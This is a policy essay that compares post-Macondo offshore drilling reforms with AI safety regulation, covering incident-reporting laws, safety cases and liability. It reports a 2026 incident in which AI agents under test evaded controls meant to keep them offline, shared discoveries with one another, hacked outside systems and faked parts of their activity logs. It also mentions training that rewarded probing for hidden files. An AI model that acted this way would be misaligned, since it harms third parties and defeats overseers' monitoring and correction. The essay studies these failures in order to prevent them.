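INPO inspects every nuclear plant in the country about every two years. At the time of the Commission's report, a typical team had about 20 people, a third of them permanent inspectors and the rest on loan from companies other than the one being inspected. They spent two weeks at the plant and several more preparing and writing up their findings. INPO then graded the plant from 1 to 5. Once a year, in a private room, INPO's president read every grade to the chief executives of all the companies, and anyone whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. Plants with good grades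 paid less for insurance.

Nuclear companies faced government shutdown orders as well as embarrassment from INPO. In the 1980s, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where workers had been sleeping on the job. The company's response did not satisfy INPO, and the federal nuclear regulator eventually ordered the plant to shut down. An INPO panel then condemned the company's plan for restarting, and several top executives lost their jobs.

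The Commission gave examples of what happens without such an agency. In 2004, US financial regulators let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The regulators abandoned it four years later, after Bear Stearns and others had badly misjudged the housing market.

The nuclear model was hard to apply to oil. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few designs, whereas rigs move between very different wells. Oil companies also worried that inspectors from rival companies would learn their secrets. The Commission still thought an institute could work, but insisted that it be separate from API, because a lobbying group with a record of opposing safety rules could not credibly police its members.

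The industry created the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 but put it inside API. Although the Center does real work on safety management and audits, it lacks the independence that the Commission considered essential.

Bhardwaj's proposal that AI companies copy the nuclear industry faces some of the same obstacles. There are few frontier labs, which makes an institute easier to organise, and an accident at one could damage them all. But the labs compete directly for customers and staff, while American electric companies in 1979 mostly served separate areas and had less to lose by opening their plants to one another. Inspectors on loan from a rival lab would see the information most useful to their employer. An AI institute might therefore need more permanent inspectors than INPO, as well as a regulator willing to act on their findings.

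### Safety cases

After the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people, Britain began requiring operators to produce a safety case for each installation, rather than relying mainly on detailed rules. The operator has to identify what could go wrong there, show how its equipment and procedures control those risks, and satisfy the regulator that its argument is sound. Norway adopted a similar approach. The MMS, by contrast, relied mostly on specific requirements, which gave companies little guidance on matters the rules didn't cover, such as the negative pressure test.

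The Commission supported its case for reform by noting that from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in US waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both places. This is good evidence that the danger depends partly on how companies and governments manage it. It is weaker evidence that safety cases prevent blowouts, because the figures cover offshore deaths in general and may reflect personal safety more than process safety. Europe also differed from the United States in other ways besides its use of safety cases.

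In *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011), the American law professor Rena Steinzor opposed importing the British safety case. She objected that safety cases are confidential in Britain, so the public cannot check them, and that the system depends on a regulator with enough skilled staff to challenge long technical documents. An agency as weak as the MMS might have accepted whatever BP sent it. Her second objection means that safety cases cannot make up for a lack of expertise in government, though it does not count against safety cases as such.

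Writers on AI like safety cases because they put the burden of proof on the developer. Nobody yet knows enough to write a detailed rulebook for frontier models, and a safety case lets a company choose its own evidence as long as the argument is sound. Buhl and colleagues recommend safety cases for both companies' internal decisions and government regulation, but acknowledge that much work remains before safety cases can play a large role in either.

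Part of that work is deciding how much risk is acceptable. The MMS generally set no numerical limits, whereas the US Environmental Protection Agency treats a lifetime health risk of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 as generally acceptable, according to Resources. AI companies have no agreed limit either. Without one, a company can use a safety case to show that it has thought carefully about its risks, but not that those risks are low enough.

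It also matters who judges a safety case. In the North Sea, an installation may not operate unless a government regulator has accepted its safety case. OpenAI has so far described safety cases as part of its own process, in which the company both writes the argument and decides whether it is convincing.

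## Reform after a disaster, and why AI may not follow the same course

Within six months of the Macondo blowout, the government issued the rule on safety management systems that the MMS had sought for years. The disaster also led to stricter rules for wells and the end of the MMS. These reforms followed an accident that everyone could see, with a culprit rich enough to pay for it. An AI disaster might be less visible or have no such culprit, so it may not lead to serious rules in the way some people expect.

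### What changed offshore

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar broke up the MMS in stages. He renamed it in June 2010, moved revenue collection to a separate office that October, and split the rest into two bureaus a year later. One of them, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), deals only with safety and environmental protection.

The rule on safety management systems came out in October 2010 and gave companies until November 15, 2011, to comply. It required practices that API had long recommended but many companies had not fully adopted. A later rule required accredited outside auditors. The National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023) calls the requirement potentially the most significant reform after Macondo.

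In October 2010 the government also issued an interim rule on well integrity, cementing and blowout preventers. The comprehensive rule took until 2016, when BSEE set requirements for well design and blowout preventers, and required a fixed minimum safety margin during drilling and real-time remote monitoring of some wells. It also required companies to report blowout preventer failures, including those found in testing. In 2019, after proposals from the industry, the agency revised the rule and let companies seek exemptions from the margin and monitoring requirements. The National Academies thought this revision left the important reforms in place. A separate revision in 2018 dropped a requirement for outsiders to verify that certain production equipment could withstand the most extreme conditions it might face.

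By 2023, safety had improved, but unevenly. Contractors do at least 80 percent of the work offshore, yet BSEE can require safety management systems only from operators, according to the National Academies' *Summary of Chapter Conclusions* (2023). At Macondo, the requirement would have covered BP but not its contractors, Transocean and Halliburton. The summary also concludes that the industry's safety data were too immature to estimate the overall risk of catastrophe, so nobody could say how much less likely another blowout had become.

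Christopher Carrigan, who doubted that capture explained the spill, finds in *Reform in Real Time* that breaking up the MMS did little to change how the people responsible for leasing, revenue and safety worked together. He also shows how quickly attention faded. In March 2010, Americans favoured energy production over environmental protection by seven percentage points in a Gallup poll. A month into the spill, they favoured the environment by 16 points, but by the following March energy was ahead again, by nine. Congress lost interest almost as fast. Offshore officials testified at 13 hearings on regulation in 2010 and only three in 2012.

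Carrigan sees some advantage in a largely symbolic reform, because it keeps a brief change in public mood from committing the country to policies it will not want later. That may be true of the break-up, but it fits the other reforms less well. The safety management rule outlasted the public's interest, probably in part because officials had worked on it for years and had a proposal ready when the well blew out.

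### AI laws that came before a disaster

Some American states have already regulated AI without waiting for a disaster. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires companies developing frontier models to publish safety frameworks and update them every year. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. New York's RAISE Act shortens the usual deadline to 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Illinois's SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026, adds an independent audit of safety practices, which no other US jurisdiction requires, according to Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026).

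Ten days later Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI's agents turned out to be responsible. The New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until 2027, so only California's was in force. A state official told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

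Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that all three laws define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only outside a test designed to provoke such deception and only if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Categories based on harm would have covered the explosion at Macondo but not the near miss in the North Sea four months earlier, when gas entered a well that had passed its test.

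California had considered a stronger law, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, after eight members of Congress called the risks behind it "hypothetical". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) makes a reasonable case for starting with a weaker law. It argues that early rules may entrench bad policies while late ones leave people exposed, and that SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. But a law meant to gather evidence should cover an incident like this one. The Office of Emergency Services replied that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is fair, but Arnold and Llerena point out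 that the required reports contain little more than a date and a short summary, so requiring more reports would add little work for companies.

The incident increased support for stronger rules. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the FRONTIER bill, a federal proposal from July 2026 with four triggers for reporting, three of which require no harm. So some rules can come before a disaster, though it may take an accident to win support for stricter ones. Whether AI accidents will win that support as effectively as Macondo did depends partly on how they differ from a blowout.

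### An accident that outsiders cannot see

The Deepwater Horizon burned for two days, and oil then poured into the Gulf for months, so people would have known about the disaster even without a reporting law.

The Hugging Face incident happened inside computers, during OpenAI's tests of its models' hacking abilities. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. In search of answers, the agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and shared their discoveries with one another. They also entered parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI connected the attack to its models on July 20 and said so publicly the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

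In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had noticed agents with forbidden internet access. But the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp how significant the agents' communication with one another was, and testing resumed. At Macondo, too, a company had a relevant warning that apparently did not reach the people who needed it.

OpenAI investigated with help from outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, separately studied why the models had behaved as they did. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. An inquiry with these limits could hardly have reached the National Commission's central finding about Macondo, that management had failed at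 three companies.

Public officials may learn more. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and called it reckless to continue testing after noticing the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and later served a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*).

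OpenAI has since isolated its test environments more strictly. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also paused some training.

An AI accident can be harder to notice than a blowout but easier to reconstruct. Much of the evidence at Macondo sank with the rig, whereas OpenAI could read the messages its agents had exchanged and much of the reasoning behind them. However, the company controls those records, and METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

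Publicity about one case can also bring out others. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It is encouraging that they came forward, but worrying that the public had not heard of these cases before.

### Who pays for the harm

In *Downwind of the Labs*, Rich Mogull (2026), chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, thinks these escapes resemble industrial accidents more than ordinary computer failures. When a faulty CrowdStrike update disabled about 8.5 million computers, everyone directly affected had chosen to install the product. Hugging Face had no such agreement with OpenAI, and Mogull compares it to someone downwind of an industrial plant. He expects governments to step in, probably clumsily, if such accidents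 continue and the labs cannot show that they are in control.

After Macondo, the law made BP pay for much of the harm to outsiders. The company pleaded guilty to manslaughter in 2012 and in 2015 agreed to settle with the federal government and five Gulf states for about $20.8 billion. Its total bill has passed $60 billion. The case against BP was unusually clear because everyone knew whose well it was and many of the losses could be counted. Federal law set a maximum penalty per barrel, which is one reason BP and the government fought over how much oil had escaped.

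Cleanup workers who became ill had much less success. They had to show that oil or the chemicals used to disperse it had caused their particular illnesses, usually without good records of their exposure, and courts dismissed most of their claims. Diffuse harm was therefore hard to prove at Macondo even though it was known who was responsible for the spill.

Under strict liability, an AI developer would pay for harm its models caused even if it had been careful. Offshore drilling already had a version of this rule under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which makes the responsible company pay for cleanup and certain damages without proof of negligence. In 2010 the Act capped those damages at $75 million, on top of cleanup costs. The cap did not apply to gross negligence or breaches of federal safety rules, and BP waived it. Cristian Trout's proposal for AI, strict liability up to a limit, has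 much the same structure.

Strict liability would help most in a case like Hugging Face's, where the victim knows which models broke in but OpenAI holds most of the evidence about whether it took reasonable care. That evidence would matter less under strict liability. The rule would do far less for someone robbed by a criminal who had used one of a dozen similar models. That victim would still have to show which model had contributed to the crime, a problem the sick cleanup workers didn't have because they knew whose oil it was.

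Hugging Face's chief executive has chosen not to sue OpenAI and instead wants $100 million worth of computing power and full records of the agents' activity, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). But a state can sue over harm to the public at large. In November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that he calls the company a public nuisance in the suit. The allegations are still unproven, but if this approach succeeds, it could deal with some diffuse harm without requiring each person to prove a loss.

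### The pace of AI

Companies had until November 15, 2011, almost 19 months after the blowout, to comply with the rule requiring safety management systems. AI can change a great deal in that time. Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If that rate held, a result that cost $58 on the day of an accident would cost about $1 by the time companies had to comply with a new rule 19 months later.

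The result depends heavily on the starting and finishing dates. The government issued the rule after about six months, and at the same rate, the cost would fall less than four-fold in that time. A model that is 58 times cheaper to run is also not 58 times more dangerous, and defenders benefit from lower prices too. But cheaper models put the same abilities within reach of more people. American bills often apply only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, according to CSIS, so a rule written after an accident could miss smaller developers who had since caught up with the model that caused it.

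Companies can act faster than legislatures, as OpenAI did within weeks of the incident, but they can reverse voluntary changes just as fast. Arnold and Llerena recommend letting agencies update reporting rules without waiting for a new law. That would help, but the offshore regulator already has this power and still falls behind. In 2023 its rules still cited the third edition of API's guidance on safety management, although API had published a fourth.

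### What engineers know how to do

The companies at Macondo could have prevented the blowout with existing methods. Engineers knew how to test cement, interpret a pressure test and send gas overboard. After the accident, regulators and industry committees could therefore draw on a large body of practice, and the American Petroleum Institute adopted or updated more than 250 safety standards.

AI developers have much less to draw on. In a February 2026 essay, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes discussed what AI can learn from high-reliability engineering, which depends on engineers knowing in detail what a system should do and what conditions it will meet. Nobody can yet specify this for a very capable AI that is supposed to work out new things for itself. Barkett and colleagues also worry that some AI failures will be too obscure for anyone to learn from.

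The Hugging Face incident only partly supports this pessimism. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning but had not applied them to these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, giving a model the instructions and software setup used in ChatGPT made it more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems during the same kind of test. These figures come from OpenAI and describe a failure it had already studied, so they may overstate how well the safeguards would handle a new one. Still, this part of the incident looks a lot like Macondo, where people did not use precautions they had.

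The cause of the models' behaviour is a harder problem. OpenAI found that during training, one of the models had increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of its tools, and that training had rewarded this. The company is now rewarding models for stopping when a task is impossible, but it does not yet know whether they will stop in unfamiliar situations.

Offshore engineers also have gaps in their knowledge. The National Academies found that their industry was much better at designing equipment than at managing the safeguards that depend on people.

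### Failures that cannot be undone

BP eventually stopped the leak, though no company had suitable equipment ready for a blowout at that depth. The industry has since set up two nonprofit companies that keep such equipment available. Eleven people died, and some of the damage to the Gulf may be permanent, but the United States could still investigate, punish BP and change the rules.

Most AI failures so far have been recoverable in the same sense. After the July incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the main model responsible. A company that controls its weights can stop running a model much more easily than BP could cap a well. Preparation matters here as well, and OpenAI is writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and building systems that could eventually stop one automatically.

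This advantage disappears if the weights get out, because no company can recall every copy people have made. An AI system that copied itself to computers its developer did not control would be even harder to stop, especially if it could resist. It is uncertain whether any system will become able to do that, but OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot" about the loss of control. Governments could not rely on reforming the rules after a failure they were unable to stop. They would have to act on smaller incidents beforehand, many of which the three state laws do not require companies to report.
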